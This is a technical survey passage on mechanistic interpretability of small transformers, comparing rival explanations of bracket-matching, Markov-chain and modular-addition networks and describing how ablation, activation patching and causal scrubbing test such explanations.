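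Among networks with a minimal first layer, those that violated balance more tended to be less accurate on long strings. During training, Wen and colleagues then put a block of nested pairs in front of a string and penalised any change in the network's logits for the original string. This made the networks more balanced and more accurate on long strings.

The experiment doesn't prove that balanced attention caused the improvement, because the penalty directly trains the network to ignore matched pairs, which it must do to handle long strings. When the researchers repeated the work with unfinished strings, the penalty still helped, but the amount of imbalance no longer predicted which networks would handle long strings well. Measuring balance is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing on long strings.

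### Can a single weight matrix identify the procedure?

Wen and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights can, with high probability, be pruned to closely approximate a target transformer by setting chosen weights to zero. This holds if the random transformer is wide enough and has four times as many layers as the target.

This works because a large supply of random numbers contains subsets that add up to almost any value. For example, we can get a weight of 0.50 from 0.83, −0.31, 0.64 and −0.02 by deleting 0.64 and adding the rest. Repeating this throughout the network reproduces the target's layers, and the spare layers can pass their input along.

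For any one matrix in the large transformer, two prunings can approximate different targets and still leave the same numbers in that matrix, because the layers that compute the targets can be elsewhere. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which target the network computes.

The proof chooses which weights to keep to fit a particular target, so it shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. It has limited practical relevance to the methods in earlier sections, since Elhage and colleagues, for instance, don't interpret any matrix alone. The theorem is a good reason to include the rest of the network in an explanation, but it gives no estimate of how misleading a trained matrix is likely to be.

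### Tidy patterns that the task doesn't need

An attention pattern can also look meaningful when the task doesn't require attention. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy a bracket string, so the output at each position is the token already there. The residual stream can supply this token without using an attention head. Yet the heads in a four-layer network with more than 96 per cent accuracy had recognisable patterns. One layer attended to a particular type of bracket, another to closing brackets, and another avoided one type of bracket entirely. A one-layer network with more than 90 per cent accuracy also seemed to attend only to closing brackets.

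A network can't determine which token to copy from the positions of the closing brackets, so these patterns don't explain how it does the task. This is an inference from what the task requires, and confirming that the heads have no effect would require an ablation. In some other copying networks, a head attended to its own position, which would be a sensible way to copy.

Wen and colleagues point to two earlier findings about language models that seem to conflict. In one, researchers disabled heads one at a time, and the most important head in a layer usually had no interpretable pattern. In the other, researchers removed heads gradually while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the surviving heads had a recognisable function. These experiments measure different things, because a head can be essential to the existing network even if a retrained network would work without it.

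### One pattern, several procedures

Different procedures can also produce much the same pattern. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The network sees a sequence from one chain and has to predict the next state. Four procedures accounted for most of what the networks did:

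| Procedure | Evidence from the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | How often each state occurs | Uses those frequencies directly |
| Bigram inference | How often each state follows each other state | Uses the observed transitions directly |
| Unigram retrieval | How often each state occurs | Weights the training chains by how well they fit |
| Bigram retrieval | How often each state follows each other state | Weights the training chains by how well they fit |

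After A B A B A B A, unigram inference gives A a probability of 4/7, while bigram inference strongly favours B. Bigram retrieval looks for training chains in which A and B tend to alternate and uses their probabilities for the state after A.

Park and colleagues followed a network with one head per layer as it trained on 64 chains. The network's main procedure changed from unigram inference to bigram inference and finally to bigram retrieval. The second head's attention was nearly uniform before training, during unigram inference, and again during bigram retrieval. It showed the stripes of an induction head only during bigram inference.

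Uniform attention suits both of the other procedures because it averages the vectors across positions, which gives the frequency of whatever they represent. This is the frequency of each state if the vectors represent single states, or of each transition if the first layer has already combined each state with the previous one. The first head's patterns fit this account, since it attended broadly during unigram inference but to the current and previous states during bigram retrieval.

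Two behavioural tests distinguished the procedures more directly. Shuffling the sequence destroys the evidence about transitions but keeps the state frequencies, so it should affect only the bigram procedures. To detect retrieval, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set of chains.

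They also tested the network on the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which the training chains would be very unlikely to generate. During bigram inference, the network continued it with 100 per cent accuracy. Later, during bigram retrieval, it followed a similar training chain instead, and accuracy fell to one third. One could not have predicted this drop from the second head's uniform pattern, because an untrained network has the same pattern.

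The evidence about mechanisms is still preliminary. The networks often blended procedures, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they need causal experiments to confirm their interpretation of the attention maps. They could partly reconstruct the training chains from the MLP's weights, as retrieval would require. With 64 chains, however, the average mismatch was only slightly lower for chains in the training set (0.11) than for chains outside it (0.13).

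### Analysing the whole network

Wen and colleagues use "myopic" to describe methods that examine individual parts of a transformer in isolation. Despite their title, they don't claim that transformers can't be understood. They write that their results don't contradict mechanistic interpretability, since researchers can still work out the circuits of a particular model, and that interpretable attention patterns can emerge in training.

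Their own uniform-attention network supports this reply. Its heat maps show almost nothing, but its values and MLP together give a complete and fairly simple explanation. The trained networks may not work this way, however. Wen and colleagues showed that those networks attend in different ways but didn't work out the full procedure in each one, so some of the differences may be unimportant variations on the same procedure.

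Other bracket networks do learn different rules from the same data. *Patterning* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which transformers classified strings of round brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data left out strings such as ") ) ( (", which have equal numbers of open and closing brackets but the wrong nesting, so the networks could succeed by either checking the nesting or comparing the two totals. Some of the independently trained networks learned the first rule and others learned the second, depending partly on their random starting weights. Even a full and correct analysis of one of these networks might therefore be wrong for another.

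## Why have the same modular-addition networks been explained in different ways?

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed modulus and keeping the remainder, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12, as on a clock. With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, and a small network can learn to answer all of them correctly. Researchers have published several explanations of how such networks work and disagree even about one pair of publicly available trained models, although networks trained on such a small task should be among the easiest to explain.

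### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, where the network gives its answer. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later.

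The trained embedding table places the numbers around circles. Each circle has a frequency k, and the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and P is the modulus, here 113. With k = 1, the numbers are in ordinary clock order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of the way around the circle from the previous one. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each.

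The proposed procedure adds the two angles. Since the network has only their cosines and sines, it needs the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

Take 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1. The 8 sits at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and the 6 sits at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60°, where 2 sits. (The angles add up to 420°, one full turn plus 60°.)

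With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. In the network for modulus 113, eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the cosines from the two frequencies rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this in several ways. The formula cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. In the MLP's activations, ten directions correspond to a cosine and a sine at each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

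These results are good evidence that the network uses these frequencies and that its output has roughly this form, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies the cosines and sines together.

### Where the multiplication happens

At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b. The weight on a is close to

A = ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants for that head, which uses a single frequency. Plotted over all pairs of inputs, this gives regular stripes.

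A head with this pattern can multiply, because its weights and its values both depend on the input. Suppose it copies the sine of whatever it attends to, and ignore β, which was smaller than α in every head. The output is

A sin(wa) + (1 − A) sin(wb) = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the last term gives −α sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that involve only a or only b. So the head has produced the sine of the summed angle, which the procedure needs.

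Only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both used frequency 42 but with opposite patterns, so their products cancelled and their main effect was to make the embeddings larger. So the MLP must have combined a and b at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Even in the two multiplying heads, |α| was below 0.3, so the plain average, with its coefficient of ½, was the larger part of the output.

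Nanda and colleagues described the multiplication as shared between the attention heads and the MLP, but later papers often attribute it to attention alone. This difference matters for the dispute that followed.

### Averaging instead of adding

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights, and both learned the task. The researchers named the angle-adding procedure the Clock and proposed a different one, the Pizza, for the network with constant attention.

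Constant attention can only average the two embeddings. For 8 + 6, the average of the points at 240° and 180° is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for the answer, 2.

This works because the midpoint's angle is either halfway between the two angles or exactly opposite that, and doubling either one gives the same angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30°, at the other end of the line from the midpoint for 8 + 6. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

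An MLP can double an angle without multiplying anything. Zhong and colleagues built an example from the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), it computes

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 8 + 6 these come to 0.32 and 0.61, the coordinates of a point at about 63°. The hours are 30° apart, so the nearest hour is still 2. An MLP can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

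The weakness of the method is visible in the formula for its logits:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's formula. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every logit is zero. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get small logits and are easy to confuse.

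The trained network partly compensated for this with three extra circles, which had double the frequencies of its three main ones. On a doubled 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so their midpoint is there too. Their sum, 8, is at 240° on the original circle, directly opposite. Similarly, 2 and 8 both move to 120°, and their sum, 10, is at 300° on the original circle. Output weights that favour the point opposite the new midpoint therefore give the right answer for exactly the pairs that the main circle can't handle. One main circle alone gave 32.8 per cent accuracy, all three main circles gave 91.4 per cent, and all six circles gave 100 per cent.

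### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared their two networks in three ways.

**Gradient symmetry.** If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the logits. If it multiplies the embeddings, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average similarity between the gradients of the logits with respect to the two embeddings was 99.37 per cent with constant attention and 33.36 per cent with ordinary attention.

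**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the correct logit depends on the distance between a and b. The logit should depend on distance in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock. The measure is the spread of correct logits among pairs the same distance apart, divided by the spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 with constant attention, meaning that distance accounted for most of the variation, and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

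When only one circle of the constant-attention network was kept, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The lower figure is about what one should expect, because the formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. Even if the logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly, a rescaled Clock formula would explain about 81 per cent of their variance.

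"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes many one-layer networks trained with different mixes of learned and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to show signs of the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention tended to show signs of the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to show signs of the Clock. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

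These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some other networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. The Clock and Pizza algorithms together may therefore describe only a minority of the trained networks.

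### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the MLP's outputs to establish that it doubles the midpoint's angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons, which are the entries of the MLP's hidden vector, double the angle. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention and modulus 59.

Each neuron has a preferred direction φ. Its activation is largest when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it pushes the output in the direction 2φ. Imagine eight neurons with preferred directions 45° apart. For 8 + 6 the midpoint lies at 210°, and only four of them have a positive input:

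| Preferred direction | Activation | Direction of output |
|---|---|---|
| 135° | 0.26 | 270° |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0° |
| 225° | 0.97 | 90° |
| 270° | 0.50 | 180° |

The midpoint's length, 0.87, would scale all the activations equally. Adding four arrows with these lengths and directions gives an arrow pointing to 63°. This is the absolute-value construction again, since its four absolute values need eight neurons.

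With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all preferred directions:

∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

Here t is the midpoint's angle. Doubling it gives w(a + b), so the right-hand side is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle to the area under the curve, so the MLP performs numerical integration.

In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the output angles were almost exactly twice the input angles. Neighbouring neurons at one frequency were about 3° apart on average, though unevenly spaced, and the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. In 100 of the 151 models, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output. In those models, the sum differed from the integral by less than 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

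Yip and colleagues also found something that complicates the distinction between the two algorithms. Across all the logits of their main model, which should have been a Pizza, the Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It contributes a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

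This term is large and positive for opposite pairs, where the Pizza term vanishes. Zhong and colleagues' extra circles also produce it, although they thought those circles contributed little to the final predictions. When Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and kept only the absolute-value part, the Pizza formula fitted with an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula with 0.85.

So a network can work like a Pizza internally but have logits that look like a Clock's, and Nanda and colleagues' 95 per cent fit to the logits can't rule out the Pizza. The distance measure isn't necessarily wrong either. It uses only the logits of correct answers, which can vary mostly with distance even if that variation is small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers.

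### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a more general description that covers both methods. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a composite modulus into problems with smaller moduli. For example, 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

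Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed amount. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, because its only factors are 1 and itself. The paper instead uses approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for some frequency. At frequency 14 with modulus 113, the numbers 105, 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours. A neuron at that frequency responds similarly to all four, while neurons at other frequencies respond to them differently. The network finds the answer where the approximate cosets overlap.

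The paper proves that a fairly small number of frequencies is enough. If a network uses m random frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own size, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 59 requires six frequencies and a modulus of 5,900 only nine. Across moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for MLPs and for transformers with constant or learned attention.

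The networks match the original theorem less closely. With modulus 66, they preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, but they often learned only one such frequency, along with several others that don't fit exact cosets. This led the researchers to the approximate version of the theorem.

The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive, because it allows a run of neighbours of almost any length. A wave that has passed through ReLU is always positive on some such run. Much of the description therefore follows from the neurons being waves. The prediction of logarithmic growth is more informative, because it could have been false.

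The paper calls its procedure an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves the lower-level details open, and describes the Clock and the Pizza as very different ways of filling them in.

### The same disc in both released models

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two models that Zhong and colleagues had released as a typical Clock and a typical Pizza. They collected all the neurons at one frequency and examined their inputs, before ReLU, for every pair of numbers. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and plotting them gave the filled disc expected of a Pizza rather than the circle expected of a Clock that had already added the angles.

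They explain the disc with a simple model of a neuron's input:

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the left and right numbers. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the expression becomes

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

If each neuron's phases for the two embeddings are equal, every neuron's input depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the embeddings' midpoint. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, which together describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus.

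Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds more networks to see whether the phases usually match, and in transformers with either kind of attention, they mostly did. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, the phases of the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.03, while each differed from those of the torus-forming MLP by at least 0.17. In the Clock model, too, neurons were most active when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza.

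The paper also says that the Clock can't occur under its theorem's assumptions. This follows directly from assuming that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, since such a sum can't contain the product that the Clock needs. The real evidence is the measurements, which show that this product term is small in trained networks, not that it is absent.

According to an appendix, some neurons in networks with learned attention have an additional term in a + b. The researchers describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity. This fits the formula for a multiplying head, which adds a smaller product term to the plain average.

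The old measures still show differences between the two kinds of transformer. Gradient symmetry separated them fairly strongly, with a statistical distance of 0.77, although neither it nor distance irrelevance could classify every network. This needn't conflict with the matching discs, because the discs describe the neurons' inputs for the 3,481 actual pairs of numbers, while a gradient describes how the output would change if the embeddings were altered slightly, which can also shift the attention weights.

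### What counts as the same algorithm

The groups compare networks at different places, so "the same algorithm" means something different to each of them:

| Account | Two networks match if they share |
|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The pattern of the logits and the symmetry of the gradients |
| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* | Wave-like neurons at a few frequencies that together single out the answer |
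| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape formed by the inputs to the neurons |

Zhong and colleagues explicitly define the Pizza algorithm by its output pattern, not by the circuit that produces it. Their two networks are different by that standard but nearly the same by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' standard. More experiments wouldn't settle which standard is right, because that depends on what one wants to predict. One can't predict much about how a network will respond to altered embeddings from the shape of its neurons' inputs, or learn much about how the MLP doubles an angle from the gradients.

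"Fourier multiplication", the original name for the Clock, is now used even more broadly. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applies the term to a recurrent network trained on modular addition, partly because interventions on the key frequencies affect accuracy. That kind of test can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both use the same frequencies.

The explanations also disagree factually about what reaches the MLP in a transformer with learned attention. In Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock, attention does the multiplication, so the MLP should receive the summed angle. But the disc in their released model is strong evidence that the MLP mostly receives the average. This is much less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, who had found only two multiplying heads and attributed part of the work to the MLP.

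A related disagreement arises mostly because researchers measured neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues described most neurons' activations after ReLU with products of sines and cosines, while the later papers described first-layer neurons' inputs before ReLU with simple sums. ReLU turns a sum of waves into something that contains products, so both descriptions can be accurate.

It is unclear how much the small product term contributes to the answers. One could test this by taking a trained transformer with learned attention and fixing every head's attention weights at one half for each number, which would remove the products and keep the averages. If accuracy barely changed, calling the network a Pizza would be reasonable.

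All these accounts start from circular embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) tries to explain why the circles form. In its theory, the output weights first settle into a plane. The training signal that reaches the embeddings then lies in the same plane, while weight decay shrinks everything outside it. Within the plane, equal spacing around a circle gives the lowest loss. An arrangement with more dimensions would separate the answers better, but that benefit is limited, while the saving in weights from using a circle grows with the modulus. The theory starts from a single plane, however, and Nanda and colleagues' network had five, so it explains why a circle forms better than why several appear together.

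### The same dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of combining two members of a group. Researchers have also trained networks on the 120 permutations of five objects, where combining two means applying one after the other and the order matters. This work, which mostly uses MLPs without attention, has produced three explanations of very similar networks.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock. They used representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each group member g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Their proposed network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the logit

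tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

For permutations of five objects, the most natural matrices are 5 × 5 tables of zeros and ones, and the trace counts how many objects stay in place. The standard representation removes a redundant dimension, which lowers the trace by 1. A candidate's logit is the number of objects it sends to the same place as the true answer, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer wrong by a single swap scores 2.

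In the main network, the standard representation and a simpler one, which records whether a permutation is odd or even, together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Other networks used different sets of representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method recurs across networks while the particular circuits vary.

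In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found cosets instead. A typical neuron's input is near zero whenever the combined permutation sends a particular object to a particular place, say object 2 to place 4. When the neuron is active, it favours the answers that don't send 2 to 4.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats this as a refutation of the account based on representations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded instead that the two accounts are compatible for a neuron's weights, and that each describes only part of the weights' structure. The standard representation can be pictured as rearranging five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Wu and colleagues found that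 each neuron's weights correspond to a pair of these vectors. Weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both of the earlier descriptions.

The vectors also show how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had explained. A complete set has one neuron for every pair of vectors, or 25 in all. The neuron for objects 2 and 4 is inactive if the correct answer sends 2 to 4. When it is active, it lowers the logits of answers that send 2 to 4. Every wrong answer receives at least some of these penalties, while the correct answer receives none. The network therefore works by elimination, much like the cancellation heads in the algebra network of Todd and colleagues.

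This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation far more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled them. The smallest suitable set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained. In many of the others, some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons didn't fit together as their account requires. Yet all of these networks matched both earlier descriptions, so those descriptions must be too general to identify the procedure on their own. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with a series of interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit,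 the results still favored that explanation.

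## How is a reading tested, and can one that passes still be wrong?

Interventions like those on the permutation networks are good evidence for a reading only if a false reading would probably fail them. The usual tests vary widely in how many false readings they can detect.

### From the heat map to the swapped key

For an induction head given the sequence A B C A, the reading is that the head attends to B because A came before it, and then copies B.

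The weakest test is to look at the heat map. If the last A attends to something other than B, the reading is wrong. But the alternative procedure, which copies the position of the earlier A and adds one, produces the same heat map, so it passes this test too.

Ablating the head tests whether the network relies on it. If B stays just as likely, either the head isn't needed or another part of the network compensates for its loss. If B becomes less likely, the head was contributing, but perhaps in another way, such as by lowering the logits of the other letters.

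A researcher can also keep the head's values and change only its attention pattern, either by freezing it at its average, as with the eight heads of Casper's network, or by replacing it with the head's pattern from another text. If the prediction stays the same, it doesn't matter where the head attends on this sequence, and a reading that depends on finding B must be false. If the prediction changes, the pattern matters, but we still don't know why the head attends to B.

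Activation patching can test why the head attends to B, and so distinguish two procedures that produce identical heat maps. An experimenter runs the network on D B C A, saves the key that the head uses for B, and inserts it into the run on A B C A. If the head finds B through its predecessor, attention to B should fall, because the inserted key records D as the predecessor instead of A. If the head uses the position-copying procedure, the key represents only B's position, which is the same in both sequences, so attention should not change.

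This test still checks only one link. A complete reading also implies that everything it leaves out is irrelevant and that all its claims are true together.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) tests all of these claims at once. The researcher draws the proposed procedure as a diagram and matches each step with a part of the network. Two inputs are equivalent for a part if the matching step gives the same result on both. If the reading is right, swapping the part's activation between equivalent inputs should not worsen the network's performance.

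Suppose the input is three numbers and the network should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the reading, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go like this:

1. Start from the output. D should find "yes", so pick another input for which D's result is also "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
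2. On that input, A's result is "yes". Pick a new input for A with the same result, such as (4, 1, 9).
3. B's result on (8, 0, 4) is "no". Pick a new input for B with the same result, such as (2, 3, 6).
4. Pick any input at all for C.
5. Compute D from these three activations and compare the network's final answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), which is yes.

In a deeper network, the researcher continues choosing backwards until they reach the embeddings. They repeat the whole process on many inputs and average the loss.

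Suppose the reading is wrong and A checks whether the first number is greater than 6. On (4, 1, 9), A and B both output "no", so the network gives the wrong answer and the loss rises. An ordinary ablation of A would have shown only that A matters.

### Results on a bracket classifier

The team applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, which labels strings of up to 40 round brackets as correctly nested or not. It was 99.99 per cent accurate on random strings. In the reading they already had, a first-layer head attends about equally to everything to the right of each position, which gives the proportion of open brackets from that position to the end. Two later heads use this to check whether the string has as many open brackets as closing ones, and a third checks that, reading from the right, open brackets never outnumber closing ones.

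On their scale, 100 per cent means scrubbing did not hurt the network's performance, and 0 per cent means the network did as badly as when they shuffled the correct labels. The first version of the reading scored 88 per cent. The team then noticed that one of the counting heads also reacted to strings that begin with a closing bracket, even when the totals matched. When they added this check to the reading, the score rose to 93 per cent.

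| Reading | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads, first version | 88% | 88% |
| Three heads, with the check on the first bracket | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the counting heads get their information | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 72% | 82% |

The score falls as the reading becomes more specific, because each extra claim permits more swaps. But a fairly high score is easy to get, because only 26 per cent of the strings are correctly nested. A program that always answered "incorrect" would be right 74 per cent of the time, not far below the 82 per cent in the last row. The scrubbed network's loss in that row is 1.22, worse than the 0.57 a program could get by giving the same odds for every string. This is partly because the scrubbed network assigns high probability to its wrong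 answers.

When the team fed the counting heads the first-layer head's output on a random string, the network still recovered 84 per cent. The claim about what the first-layer head supplies therefore accounts for only four points of the 88 per cent for the counting heads' information.

### Results on induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, by the same team, tests the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The team picked two induction heads by eye. At words where induction tends to help, replacing these heads' output with their output on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each percentage below is the share of this gap that a version of the account recovered.

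| Version | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Simplify three of those heads in the queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

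In the standard account, the queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and the keys come only from the previous-token head. The claims about values and keys each look tolerable on their own, but the one about queries does not, and all three together recover only 35 per cent.

In the second version, the team let the induction heads use what every first-layer head moves from the current and previous tokens, but took the first-layer attention patterns from an unrelated text. The improvement to 62 per cent shows that the induction heads rely on these other heads, even when the patterns don't fit the sentence. The third version allows that an induction head may prefer places where two tokens in a row match.

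Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so patterns from another text misrepresent them badly. Running them normally, along with the previous-token head, raised the score to 91 per cent, but that reading barely specifies what these heads do. So in the last version, the team treated three of the heads as attending only to the current token when they supply the queries. This should give nearly the same output, since all copies of a token have the same embedding. This more specific reading recovered 86 per cent.

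The standard account is clearly incomplete for this model. The 86 per cent is harder to interpret, because the team used the score to choose each refinement. Chan and colleagues also warn that scrubbing can pass a reading that is false or incomplete in important ways. For example, a reading that uses the wrong feature loses little of its score if that feature nearly always agrees with the right one, as the plain count check did in the bracket classifier. One of them later described being confused about what the percentages mean, and proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs on which the network fails.

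### Predicting a failure

One researcher did this with attention-only transformers of 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each training sequence repeated a block of six random letters four times. One model had two layers. Another had a single layer with "smeared" keys, which mix each position's key with the previous position's key, so one layer is enough to make induction possible.

In both models, the table for the direct path had a copying score close to −1, so every letter lowered its own logit. This makes sense in training, where a random letter follows itself only once in 26 times. But it also means the models should do badly on blocks such as AABBCC, and they did.

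The researcher also inferred from the attention patterns and eigenvalues that the two-layer model copies from the earliest suitable place, while the one-layer model copies from the most recent. If so, when the models are given XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, two strings that never occur together in training, the two-layer model should go back to XYZRST and the one-layer model should repeat ABCDEF.

| Loss on | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
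|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Sequences with doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Returning to the earlier block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeating the recent block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The second prediction is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the doubled letters are. The models perform similarly on ordinary sequences, so we couldn't have predicted from that how differently they would behave here, although the one-layer model's preference is weak. Any network that had learned that doubles are rare would struggle with doubled letters, wherever it stored the rule.

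### What replaces the missing part

The result of an ablation depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing output. Suppose a head always outputs 5 and later layers rely on this constant. Replacing the output with its average, also 5, changes nothing, but replacing it with zero may break the network even though the head carries no information about the input.

Replacing a part's output with its average can also mislead. Suppose a head outputs 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and an MLP then takes the absolute value. The sign doesn't matter, so swapping in the head's output from another input has no effect. But the average is 0, a value the head never produces, and using it changes the MLP's result from 1 to 0. Chan and colleagues therefore take replacements from other inputs, because they want to know whether a part's output carries relevant information, not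 whether the network would work without the part.

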